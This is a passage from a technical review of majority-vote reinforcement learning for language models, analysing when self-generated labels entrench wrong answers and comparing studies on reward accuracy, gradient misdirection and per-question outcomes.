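In He and colleagues' derivation, the odds can grow without limit because the reference model changes along with the model being trained. If the penalty instead uses a fixed copy of the original model, the odds can reach at most e^(1/β) times their original value, and further rounds with the same majority answer do not raise this limit. In the worked example, the wrong answer would rise to 64% and stay there, and the correct answer would keep 18%.

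This also limits Zhang and colleagues' proposition. Their objective penalizes moving away from the initial model, and for any positive penalty the optimal probability is below 1.

The cap helps less when β is small. For a wrong answer that starts at 40%, the cap is 83% when β is 0.5 and 99.99% when β is 0.1. When He and colleagues added a penalty with β at 0.005, it delayed the collapse of training by only about 40 steps. At that setting, the cap is too close to 100% to measure the difference. GRPO weakens the cap further because it divides by the standard deviation, which increases the difference in advantage between majority and minority responses from 2 at 50% agreement to 3.3 at 90%.

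With a strong penalty, the model could still produce the correct answer, but the wrong answer would remain the most common. The penalty would also limit improvement on questions where the majority is right, which is presumably one reason developers keep it small or leave it out.

### A race between two close answers

In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that the majority never changes and calculated the chance that it does. They studied questions with a fixed set of single-token answers, such as the letters of a multiple-choice question. The model computes a raw score for each answer and converts the scores to probabilities. They counted a question as locked in once one answer's probability reached 95%.

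Suppose eight responses give A four votes, B three and C one. A gets a reward of 1, and B and C get 0. In the simplest version of the update, each answer's score changes by the step size × its share of the votes × (its reward − 0.5), where 0.5 is the winning share. A's score rises by 0.25 steps, while B's falls by 0.19 and C's by 0.06, so the gap between A and B widens by 0.44 steps. In the next group, B may win by luck, which would narrow the gap.

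The leading answer wins more votes on average, which widens its lead, and this effect strengthens as the lead grows. Chance in the votes can widen or narrow the lead. It can reverse a small lead, but once the leader is clearly ahead, the average effect dominates. Hwang and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs from a close start with groups of eight. In 90% of them, the leader changed for the last time long before the typical run reached 95%.

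For two close leaders, they proved a formula for the outcome. Let g be the starting gap, which equals the logarithm of the leader's probability divided by the runner-up's. Let η be the step size and σ a constant that adds up the noise of the votes over the race. Then

probability that the runner-up wins ≈ Q(g / (σ√η)),

where Q(x) is the chance that a draw from the standard normal distribution exceeds x. The formula becomes exact as the steps become very small. In simulations with eight answers, its average error was about 0.1 percentage points at a step size of 0.1 and 1.4 points at a step size of 1.

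In several of Hwang and colleagues' examples with groups of eight, σ is close to 0.45. At σ = 0.45, the formula gives the runner-up the following chances.

| Starting shares | Step size 0.1 | Step size 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 39% | 43% | 29% |
| 40% and 36% | 23% | 1% |
| 40% and 30% | 2% | practically 0 |

If the leader is wrong and the runner-up is right, training corrects the model's answer only if the runner-up wins. Smaller training steps make that less likely, because more votes decide the outcome and the random variation among them averages out. In this simplified model, a wrong answer with a ten-point lead is already close to permanent.

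When several answers start close to the top, each has a chance of winning that depends on its starting position, but a correct answer that starts well behind them has almost no chance. Hwang and colleagues proved that the most probable answer gains on every other answer on average. When two answers are nearly tied for the lead, both gain on the rest, so a trailing answer would need luck to close a gap that starts large and tends to grow. They simulated questions with two answers starting at about 20% each and six others at about 10% each. None of the six won in any of several batches of 40,000 runs.

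### How shared parameters shift the race

The formula assumes that the model can change each answer's score separately. In a real network, all the scores depend on the same parameters, so an update that lowers C's score also changes A's and B's. Hwang and colleagues measure these side effects with a table of numbers called the kernel, which records how an update to one answer's score changes the others.

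Trailing answers fall on average, and this also pulls down the leading answer more closely linked to them in the kernel. Hwang and colleagues call this *spillover*. In one of their examples, two tied leaders receive equal average updates, but after spillover one rises three times as much as the other. Tied answers then no longer have equal chances, and an answer that is slightly behind can still be the favourite.

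Their corrected formula adds a term B for the accumulated spillover:

probability that the runner-up wins ≈ Q((g + B) / (σ√η)).

A negative B favours the runner-up. The value of σ also changes slightly. As the steps get smaller, B stays roughly the same but the noise in the denominator shrinks, so the kernel can decide a close race almost regardless of chance. The assumption in He et al. that the majority is stable can therefore fail even with very large votes. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so spillover may help a correct runner-up win or make a correct leader lose.

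Shared parameters also create exceptions to the rule that trailing answers lose, even without spillover. Hwang and colleagues constructed a kernel that has no spillover, and a trailing answer still won 90% of the simulated runs. They can detect such cases in advance from the kernel and the starting scores. In their experiments, this check flagged between 0.5% and 14% of runs, depending on the setting. Among the flagged runs with three or more close answers, a third answer won between 31% and 61% of the time.

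### Experiments on multiple-choice questions

Hwang and colleagues tested their account on ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Each model got 500 questions and had to answer with a letter immediately, without written reasoning. In most runs, the model trained on one question until a letter reached 95%.

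Before training, the researchers measured the kernel for each question, simulated each run 2,000 times and saved the forecasts. For comparison, they fitted a statistical model to the actual outcomes using the starting gap, the leader's probability and the spread of the answers. They scored both with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (lower is better). On new settings of the smaller Qwen model, the simulation scored 0.149 and the fitted model about 0.224. The simulation also scored better on the other two models and with a different optimiser, although it used no outcome data.

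Forecasts this good are fairly strong evidence that the race correctly describes what happens in these runs. The exact probabilities were less reliable. They were somewhat too extreme for the two small models in new settings and too cautious for the 7B model, and Hwang and colleagues do not claim that the probabilities are calibrated. An earlier version of the formula, without spillover, fitted the results only if the researchers inflated the step size by a factor of 12 to 40.

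The most relevant results come from the 113 of 500 questions on which the smaller Qwen model's most common answer was wrong and its second most common was right.

| Responses per vote | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs won by the correct runner-up | 19.2% | 15.0% | 14.7% | 11.8% |
| Forecast before training | 18.5% | 15.3% | 13.2% | 11.1% |

Training corrected the answer in about one-eighth to one-fifth of runs, and did so less often with larger votes. Hwang and colleagues chose the questions to cover a range of starting gaps, so the rates could differ on an ordinary set of questions. They also excluded questions where one letter already had 95% or more, and a wrong answer that dominant would have been even harder to displace.

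To test whether lock-in lasts, they trained on sets of 64 questions at once for 300 steps in total, continuing after the questions had locked in. The model's answer did not later change on any of the 1,792 decided questions. That number counts 14 sets of 64 questions under two optimisers, so there were far fewer distinct questions, and 300 steps is not a long run. The result still matters because only updates from the other 63 questions could have changed a locked-in answer.

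Before lock-in, the other questions in the set strongly influenced each question's gap. A question's own update supplied 80% of the total push on its gap in sets of two, but only 8% in sets of 64. In the large sets, the initial leader won on 68% of the questions, compared with a forecast of 83% for the same questions trained separately. Questions trained together also locked into the same letter more often than questions trained apart. The question-by-question argument therefore describes the end of training better than the beginning, because a locked-in answer stays, but the initial leader locks in less often when many questions are trained together.

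These experiments are much simpler than ordinary majority-vote training. A model that answers with one letter has no reasoning to reward. In TTRL, the update also reinforces every step that led to the majority answer, and other answers may share some of those steps. Open-ended questions also have no fixed list of answers. Hwang and colleagues left out GRPO's clipping rule and the penalty for drifting from a reference model, and they list long reasoning, free-form answers and larger models as open questions. Their description of a race between close answers may well carry over to those settings, but the measured rates probably do not.

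### When the correct answer leads

People who make this case agree that the same process helps whenever the correct answer is the most common one. According to He and colleagues, majority-vote training is a form of sharpening, which helps when the model's confidence matches correctness and hurts when it does not. If the correct answer had started at 40% in the worked example, three full rounds would have raised it to 93%.

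A model can become much more accurate even as all of its wrong majorities become permanent. Suppose the correct answer leads with 40% of the responses on 70 of 100 questions, while on the other 30 a wrong answer leads and the correct one gets 30%. A single response is then right 37% of the time. If training makes the model always give its initial majority answer, average accuracy rises to 70%, which hides the fact that the model can no longer answer the other 30 questions correctly.

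The argument treats each question separately, which also implies a limit on accuracy. Training could at most make the model always give its original majority answers, so its accuracy could not exceed that of the original vote, apart from a few lucky reversals. But Huang and colleagues' PaLM-540B exceeded that limit on problems outside its training set, where its accuracy with voting also rose. Training on some questions must therefore have changed the majority answer on others, and the argument gives no way to predict whether such changes will, on balance, correct errors or spread them.

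## The case that wrong majority labels do little harm

Zuo and colleagues found that a trained model can do much better than the original model's vote. It could do little better if training on one question had no effect on the others. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, a set of 83 problems from American mathematics competitions. Afterwards, a single response was more accurate than the original model's vote among 16 responses by over 20 percentage points. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points to a similar result on MATH-500, where training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-response vote from 66.4% to 85.2%. On the same benchmark, Zuo and colleagues found that the 7B model improved almost as much as it did under gold training.

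Part of this gain may come from better formatting. In *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), 33% of the untrained 1.5B model's responses to 370 MATH-500 questions had no readable final answer, compared with fewer than 2% after majority-vote training. However, losing a third of 64 votes at random would rarely change the winner, so formatting could explain a large rise in the vote's accuracy only if the unreadable answers were concentrated on particular questions.

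Zuo and colleagues argue that wrong labels do little harm because most rewards are correct even when the label is wrong. Wilson and colleagues argue that a question's label barely influences how the model comes to answer that question.

### Correct rewards from a wrong label

In the earlier group of ten responses, the two stray errors received the correct reward of 0 even though the label was wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". A wrong label gives the wrong reward only to responses that match it and to responses that are correct, so on a question with a wrong majority

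reward accuracy = 1 − (share giving the majority answer) − (share giving the correct answer).

The result depends on how widely the wrong answers are scattered. The table compares the earlier group with a more scattered one.

| | Concentrated group | Scattered group |
|---|---|---|
| Responses giving A, the wrong majority answer | 5 | 2 |
| Correct responses | 3 | 1 |
| Other wrong responses | 2 | 7, all different |
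| Reward accuracy | 20% | 70% |
| Advantage of each A response | +1 | +2 |
| Advantage of every other response | −1 | −0.5 |

Real errors can be even more scattered. When Zuo and colleagues began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the responses. This majority answer was correct on 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Every reward is correct when the majority is right, so these figures imply a reward accuracy of about 87% on the problems where it was wrong. Label accuracy rarely exceeded 50% during training, while reward accuracy stayed above 75%.

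Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect in *TR-ICRL*, using a method that puts the rewards into the model's prompt and leaves its parameters unchanged. With eight responses per question, label accuracy was 16.6% on AIME 2024 and 20.0% on AIME 2025, while reward accuracy was 71.7% and 73.3%.

Zuo and colleagues draw the odd conclusion that a weaker model may receive more accurate rewards, because its mistakes are more numerous and more scattered. In an extreme case, a model gives ten different wrong answers to a question and the program breaks the tie by choosing one of them. Nine of the ten rewards are then correct. But training on gold labels would reward none of the ten, so the model would learn nothing from the question, whereas majority-vote training reinforces an arbitrary wrong answer.

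Reward accuracy is a poor guide here because it counts every reward equally, while the update gives more weight to rarer rewards. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the positive ones carry half of the total push. When the majority is wrong, that half goes entirely to wrong answers, so at most 50% of the push can be in the right direction. In the scattered group, 70% of the rewards are correct, but only 44% of the push (3.5 out of 8) is in the right direction. In the concentrated group, only 20% of the push is in the right direction.

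Correctly giving the other wrong answers zero reward doesn't help the correct answer catch up with A, either. In He and colleagues' derivation, training shrinks the probability of every minority answer, including the correct one, by the same factor.

The damage is less likely to last when the wrong answers are scattered. In the scattered group, A leads by a single vote, so another answer may well win next time, and training pushes towards different wrong answers will not build up. In the concentrated group, A will probably win again. The lucky-hit argument is therefore a good reason to worry less about scattered errors, but it gives little reassurance about concentrated ones.

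### An audit of the remaining reward errors

Shen and colleagues compared every reward in several training runs with the gold label to see how often the rewards were wrong. Their first run trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the 370 MATH-500 questions for 90 updates.

Reward accuracy in that run was 94.67% over the first 15 updates and 94.21% over the last 15, so training did not remove the reward errors. In the last 15 updates, 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong answers, and the rest were correct answers that received no reward. Rewards for wrong answers have to be at least as common, because a wrong majority answer always has at least as many responses as the correct one. Over the whole run, 4,363 wrong responses were rewarded and 1,116 correct responses were not, so on questions with a wrong majority, the winning answer outnumbered the correct answer by about four to one.

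The same audit of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found many more errors. The percentages below follow from Shen and colleagues' counts for each complete run.

| Model and questions | Reward accuracy | Correct responses that got a reward | Wrong responses that got a reward | Share of errors that rewarded a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 94.1% | 98.1% | 12.5% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 75.7% | 98.5% | 57.8% | 96% |
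| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMC 2023 | 61.5% | 98.6% | 64.8% | 99% |

In the AMC run, lucky hits covered only about a third of the wrong responses, and nearly half of all positive rewards went to wrong answers. Accuracy still rose from 12.4% to 49.5%, but gold training reached 88.2%. After majority-vote training, the model produced at least one correct answer in 32 attempts on only 50% of the questions, compared with 95% after gold training. Since average accuracy was also close to 50%, the model must have been right almost every time on half of the questions and wrong every time on the rest. The run covered only 40 questions with one random seed, but it shows that majority-vote training can raise accuracy substantially and still leave the model stuck on wrong answers.

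### Training on labels known to be wrong

Zuo and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning tolerates a fair number of wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and found that random errors mostly slow learning. They use a measure called J, the share of correct responses rewarded minus the share of wrong responses rewarded. If errors depend only on whether a response is correct, a positive J scales down the learning signal but keeps its direction. A J of zero removes the signal, and a negative J reverses it.

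In Shen and colleagues' three runs, J was about 0.86, 0.41 and 0.34. If the errors were random, even the run with the lowest J would only have learned more slowly. But majority-vote errors are clustered by question. J is 1 on questions where the majority is right and negative where it is wrong, because then no correct response is rewarded and some wrong ones are. J is −0.71 in the concentrated group of ten and −0.22 in the scattered one. A positive average therefore combines questions where training rewards correct answers with questions where it rewards only wrong ones.

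Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such labels in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They usually trained on 2,048 questions that the model had answered correctly at least once and wrongly at least once in 16 attempts. They replaced the gold label on a chosen share of the questions with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Most models did about as well on test questions with up to 30% wrong labels as with none. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels. Llama models on the same subjects, and a Qwen model on puzzles about graphs, did worse once half of the labels were wrong. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with wrong labels as with correct ones, so it seems to have fitted the wrong answers easily.

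*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports less favourable results. Models trained on wrong labels stayed behind models trained on clean ones on three benchmarks, and on AIME they showed signs of collapse after 400 steps. Five modified training algorithms did no better than ordinary GRPO. Even so, Gupta and Joshi put the loss on MATH-500 at only 9.0 points when every label was one of the model's own wrong answers. This small loss suggests that much of the improvement on this benchmark doesn't depend on correct labels. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

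All of these experiments used fixed wrong labels, so a model that drifted towards a wrong label could not make that label worse. When Rahman and colleagues used majority votes instead and trained for longer, only models specialised in mathematics improved. Some of the other models failed by collapsing into a single output, which is a separate problem. Still, tolerating fixed wrong labels on some questions is weak evidence that a model can safely produce all of its own labels.

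### One update for many questions

The model's *parameters* are the numbers that determine how it responds. For each question, training computes a *gradient*, the direction to change the parameters to make responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. An update adds up the gradients from a batch of questions and changes the parameters once. Wilson and colleagues argue that the effect of a wrong label depends on this sum, because every question in the batch changes the model's answers to all the others.

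They first tested how strongly a question's own gradient affects the model's output on that question. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along the question's own gradient changed the output only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another question's gradient. In two Qwen3 models, with batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in the model's output on that question. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with batches of 64, it accounted for 0.83%.

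These percentages make the influence look smaller than it is. Their measure of change grows with the square of the step, so a step ten times smaller produces about a hundredth of the change. The relative sizes of the pushes are therefore the square roots of these shares. A share of 0.38% corresponds to a push about 6% as large as the whole batch's, and 0.83% to one about 9% as large. These are close to the 8% that Hwang and colleagues found for sets of 64 questions. A question's own label is still a minor influence in a large batch, but not a negligible one, especially if the question comes up many times.

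Wilson and colleagues then examined 76 questions with a wrong majority in the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base. On 82% of them, a small step along the majority-vote update would have made the correct answer more likely. They measured how well the update matched each question's gold gradient using the *cosine*, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The other questions in the batch contributed 0.075 to this cosine on average, compared with 0.074 when they had gold labels. The question's own wrong label contributed a slightly positive 0.007, possibly because the right and wrong labels both make many of the same wrong answers less likely.

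### Shrinkage and misdirection

For any batch, the majority-vote update and the gold update differ only because of questions with a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues split this difference into two parts:

majority-vote update = (1 − β) × gold update + E,

where E is at right angles to the gold update. The number β measures *shrinkage*, the share of the gold update that the majority vote fails to deliver. *Misdirection*, R, is the length of E divided by the length of the gold update. Shrinkage slows learning, while misdirection changes what the model learns.

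Slightly less accurate labels can shrink the update a lot. Twenty steps into training, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the model's responses using votes from the original model, which were right on 33% of the questions, compared with 35% for the current model's votes. The original model's votes produced only 63% of the gold update, while the current model's produced 98%. This is a good reason to take a new vote at each step, as TTRL does.

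How far wrong labels misdirect the model depends on how their training updates add up. If 100 updates of equal size all point the same way, their sum is 100 times as long as one update. If their directions are unrelated, they largely cancel, and the sum is only about ten times as long. Correct labels tend to push the model in a partly shared direction, so their total effect eventually grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the total effect of unrelated errors grows only with the square root of that number.

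For a batch of B questions, of which a share ε have wrong labels, Wilson and colleagues prove that

R² = ε × (sₑ²/s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

Here sₑ and s_g are the typical sizes of the errors and the gold gradients on single questions, counting only the part of each error perpendicular to the gold update. The numbers ρₑ and ρ_g measure how closely the errors agree in direction with each other across questions, and likewise for the gold gradients. If ρₑ is zero, R shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, whatever the share of wrong labels. If ρₑ is positive, R never falls below ε(sₑ/s_g)√(ρₑ/ρ_g), however large the batch.

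The table shows the misdirection R when half of the labels are wrong, single errors are as large as single gold gradients, and ρ_g is 0.02.

| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors (ρₑ = 0) | Weakly shared errors (ρₑ = 0.005) | Errors as shared as the gold signal (ρₑ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

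At the start of training, Qwen3-4B-Base had a ρ_g of 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.007 on questions where it was wrong. The errors were roughly 30 to 60 times less aligned, about the same as for a random reward. When labels were deliberately flipped in an experiment, the update also kept its direction if the flips were random, but not if they followed a shared rule.

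The theorem covers only misdirection. If wrong labels are so common that the shrinkage β reaches 1, the gold update disappears, and above 1 it reverses. Unrelated errors are therefore harmless, whatever their rate, only while β stays below 1. In Wilson and colleagues' measurements on questions with both right and wrong responses, β never exceeded 0.15 with current votes.

This result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' 2026 limit on the error of a model trained on majority votes. The limit includes a term for wrong majorities that more questions cannot reduce, but it is an upper bound, so a trained model's error can be much lower. Wilson and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which correct labels on some questions improve the answers to others.

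### Comparing the updates on five models

Wilson and colleagues compared the two updates on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they sampled 16 responses per question and stored a compressed gradient for every response. This let them calculate the update under either reward from the same responses.

Even two gold updates differ if they come from different questions. The researchers therefore split the questions into halves and measured the cosine between the gold updates on the two halves, which gives a realistic ceiling for how well any two updates can agree. They then compared the majority-vote update on one half with the gold update on the other.

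| Model | Questions compared | Gold with gold | Majority vote with gold | Noise-corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 164 | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 636 | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 151 | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 247 | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 208 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

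The last column gives the estimated cosine between the two updates if the number of questions were unlimited. Chance differences between the halves lower every measured cosine. To correct for this, the researchers divided the cosine between majority vote and gold by the square root of the product of two other cosines, gold with gold and majority vote with majority vote. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this gives 0.360/√(0.371 × 0.352), or about 1.00. Sampling error can push the estimate above 1, the maximum for a true cosine.

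On average, the majority-vote update therefore points in nearly the same direction as the gold update on all five models. The estimates allow for some difference, since a cosine of 0.965 corresponds to an angle of about 15 degrees. Single updates differ more than the average does. For Qwen3-4B-Base, R was 0.43 at the start of training, so the majority-vote update was about 22 degrees from the gold update for the same questions. After 20 steps, the angle was 14 degrees.

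The agreement may again partly reflect formatting. At the start of training, only 67% of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses had a readable answer. Both rewards give 0 to a response without one, so both train the model to finish its solutions and present the answer properly. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from better reasoning.

### The questions left out

The comparison includes only questions on which some of the 16 responses were right and some were wrong. On other questions the gold rewards are all equal, so there is no gold gradient to compare with. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this restriction removed 92 of 256 questions.

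In Wilson and colleagues' batch, the majority was right on 88 questions (34.4%) and wrong on 168. The 164 questions in their comparison consist of those 88 and 76 with a wrong majority. The comparison therefore appears to have left out the other 92, more than half of the questions with a wrong majority, and the counts suggest that the model got none of those 92 right in any response.

Any question with a nearly unanimous wrong answer is likely to be among the missing questions, though some of those may have had scattered errors instead. Suppose 15 of 16 responses give one wrong answer and the last gives a different wrong answer. Training on gold labels would get no signal from this question, while majority-vote training would push the model further towards the first answer. If all 16 responses give the same wrong answer, neither method gets a signal, and comparing their gradients cannot show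 whether updates from other questions will correct the error.

In an appendix, Wilson and colleagues repeated the comparison with all 256 questions. The noise-corrected cosine was 0.985, with an interval of 0.940 to 1.073, so the average direction changed little if at all. But R rose from 0.43 to 0.75, and the majority-vote update grew from 1.14 to 1.62 times the length of the gold update. The originally omitted questions therefore add considerable misdirection to a single update, but this misdirection may still cancel out over many updates if the errors are unrelated.

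### Where the authors expect it to fail

Similar updates did not lead to equally good models. After 20 steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500, using 64 responses per question, had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with gold training. The majority answer did change from wrong to right on some questions outside the training set. In a separate test after ten steps, doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap, so random errors in the direction of individual updates probably don't explain it. The training runs lasted only 26 steps and used one model.

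Wilson and colleagues expect majority-vote training to fail when the same questions come up repeatedly, because the errors on those questions can accumulate. Their run drew on about 29,000 problems and would have used fewer than a quarter of them, whereas Zuo and colleagues went through the 30 AIME problems 80 times. Small question sets also limit how much the errors can cancel out. In the three models that Wilson and colleagues measured, the shared part of the gold signal outweighed the part specific to single questions only when a batch exceeded 37 to 66 questions, depending on the model. AIME has too few problems for a batch that large, and Shen and colleagues used only ten questions per update on AIME and AMC.

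They also predict failure for widely shared misconceptions, where errors on many questions push the model in the same direction. Their comparison on general mathematics problems could easily miss a misconception that affects only a small class of questions. Suppose 2% of the questions share a misconception and their errors all point in the same direction. If ρ_g is 0.02 and single errors are as large as single gold gradients, the floor on R is 0.02 × √(1/0.02), or 0.14. With no shrinkage and all other errors canceling, the cosine between the two updates is still 0.99, which lies inside all five intervals in the table. Majority-vote training could therefore entrench the misconception while its average update stayed almost the same as the gold update.

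## What happens to questions the model starts out getting wrong

Average accuracy rises both when training corrects wrong majority answers and when the model becomes more consistent on questions whose majority answer was already right. To tell these apart, three research groups have followed individual questions through training. In one group's runs, the models learned to solve almost none of the questions they started out doing badly on, but in another's, training corrected a fifth of the wrong majority answers within 20 steps.

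The experiments differ in whether researchers tracked questions the model trained on or held-out questions, which it never trained on. When the majority answer to a training question is wrong, the model is rewarded for it every time the question comes up. A wrong answer to a held-out question gets no reward, and only updates from other questions can change it.

### Sorting questions by outcome

For *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) trained three models with TTRL on MATH-500, AMC and the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. They took each vote over 64 responses and did not penalize the models for drifting from a reference model. The models went through the AIME sets 60 times and the other two sets 30 times, so the study covers only questions the models trained on repeatedly.

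For each problem, the researchers averaged the share of correct responses over the first three checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and again over the last five. They then sorted the problems into six categories.

| Category | Share correct at the start | Share correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | At least 70% | At least 60% |
| Degraded | At least 50% | More than 20 points lower |
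| Learned | Below 15% | At least 50% |
| Always wrong | Below 15% | Below 50% |
| Marginal degraded | 15% to 70% | More than 15 points lower |
| Marginal stable | 15% to 70% | Higher, unchanged or up to 15 points lower |

Across all three models on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, 44.5% of the problems were always answered correctly, 21.6% degraded and 0.7% were learned, so degraded problems outnumbered learned ones by 31 to 1. Lin and colleagues conclude that most of the reported gains from TTRL come from sharpening answers the model could already produce.

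The ratio depends heavily on the definitions. A problem that falls from 75% to 50% correct counts as "degraded", but one that climbs from 50% to 75%, or from 20% to 100%, counts as "marginal stable". The conditions also overlap, since a fall from 95% to 70% fits both "degraded" and "stable always right".

One model also dominates the total.

| Model, on MATH-500 | Stable always right | Degraded | Learned |
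|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.8% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Llama's 269 degraded MATH-500 problems make up nearly four-fifths of the degraded cases behind the 21.6% figure. Excluding all of Llama's MATH-500 results would lower the figure to about 7%.

### Degraded questions started out right

A degraded problem began with at least half of its responses correct, so its majority answer was almost certainly right. Under the question-by-question argument, training should lock in that answer. Llama instead degraded on 269 of the 283 MATH-500 problems in the "degraded" and "stable always right" categories, with an average fall of 63 percentage points. Updates from other questions or a general breakdown of the model must have caused most of this damage, rather than each question's own vote.

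The training settings may have contributed. Lin and colleagues collected responses to eight questions at a time but updated the model on each question separately, so no other question could offset a wrong label within an update. When He and colleagues updated on one question at a time in their own majority-vote runs, training collapsed within 20 steps. Updating on 64 questions at once was the most stable setting they tested.

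The reported accuracy scores are also hard to reconcile with the categories. Weighting each category's average change by its size implies that Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 fell by about 36 points, but Lin and colleagues report a rise from 43.9% to 52.1%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same calculation implies a fall of about 9 points, but the reported accuracy rose from 77.2% to 81.0%. The two sets of numbers cannot describe the same responses from the same checkpoints, however "degraded" is defined.

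One possible explanation is that accuracy rose early and fell later, and the accuracy scores come from the best checkpoint. The starting figure averages three checkpoints, so it may already include early gains. Qwen3-4B fits this pattern. The original model scored only 52.9% on MATH-500, but 74.4% of the problems were counted as starting with at least 70% of responses correct. Both could be true of the original model only if it were right almost exactly 70% of the time on those problems and almost never on the rest. If this explanation is right, accuracy on many degraded problems fell from a peak the model reached during training.

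Llama's 52.1% is also well below the 61.6% that Zuo and colleagues reported for TTRL with the same model and benchmark. So the run that produced most of the degraded problems seems to have gone unusually badly, and 21.6% is a poor estimate of how much damage majority-vote training normally does.

### Questions that started out wrong

The "learned" and "always wrong" categories are more relevant to entrenchment because they contain the problems for which fewer than 15% of the model's initial responses were correct. The counts below are calculated from Lin and colleagues' percentages for two of the models.

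| Model and questions | Problems that started below 15% correct | Problems that reached at least 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 183 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC | 47 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 24 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 104 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AMC | 39 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 23 | 0 |

The models learned 6 of these 420 problems, or 1.4%. Few of the others can have come close, since the average change on the always-wrong MATH-500 problems was zero for both models.

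This count is better evidence of permanent errors than the number of degraded problems, but it has two gaps. Lin and colleagues compared TTRL only with other methods that use no labels, so some of these problems may also have been too hard to learn from gold labels. This count also leaves out problems where the majority answer was wrong but 15% to 50% of the responses were right, and those should be the easiest to correct.

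### The extinction window

Lin and colleagues also tracked how often the correct answer won the vote on problems that ended up degraded or always wrong. For Llama on MATH-500, it won about 58% of the time at the start of training and almost never by the final third. They call the early period, in which the correct answer can still win, the *correct-answer extinction window*.

Lin and colleagues describe how a correct answer and a plausible wrong one compete during training, much as they do in Hwang and colleagues' model. The *flip rate*, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, rises during this competition and collapses when it ends. For Llama on MATH-500, 41.1% of the responses were correct while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it collapsed. Performance rarely recovered on problems where it had degraded, which agrees with Hwang and colleagues'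 finding that locked-in answers did not change again. Lin and colleagues built a correction method around the flip rate.

The window lasted for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on AIME. The changeover often happened quickly on degraded problems from all three models. In about 70% of these problems, a wrong answer already made up at least half of the responses during the early phase of training.

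Most of the correct votes lost in the fall from 58% probably came from questions that the model started out getting right. Degraded problems make up 60% of the two categories combined, so the starting figure is about what one would expect if the correct answer led on nearly all of the degraded problems and almost none of the others. The fall therefore does not show that correct minority answers disappeared on questions that the model started out getting wrong.

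### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues removed the influence of other questions by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random MATH-500 problems. Each run made 100 passes over its problem, with eight responses per pass. They judged the result by the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

These runs used an entropy measure as the reward instead of a majority vote. Each response earned the average log-probability of its tokens, so the model got more reward for text to which it already assigned high probability. Like a majority vote, this reward favours outputs the model is already likely to produce, but the most common answer can differ from the answer in the most probable response.

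On 22 of the 25 problems, training did not change whether the greedy answer was correct. Two problems went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. The model became more certain in all 25 runs. On the two corrected problems, the highest-reward response was usually correct even while the greedy answer was wrong, so the reward happened to favour the correct answer. On the problem that got worse, the highest-reward response alternated between right and wrong.

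The 22 unchanged problems include ones the model answered correctly from the start, so the experiment doesn't show how often wrong answers persist. It does support the view that a model trained on a single question usually keeps its initial answer. The majority answer also never changed in He and colleagues' four runs with an actual vote, each on one problem, which is consistent with this view.

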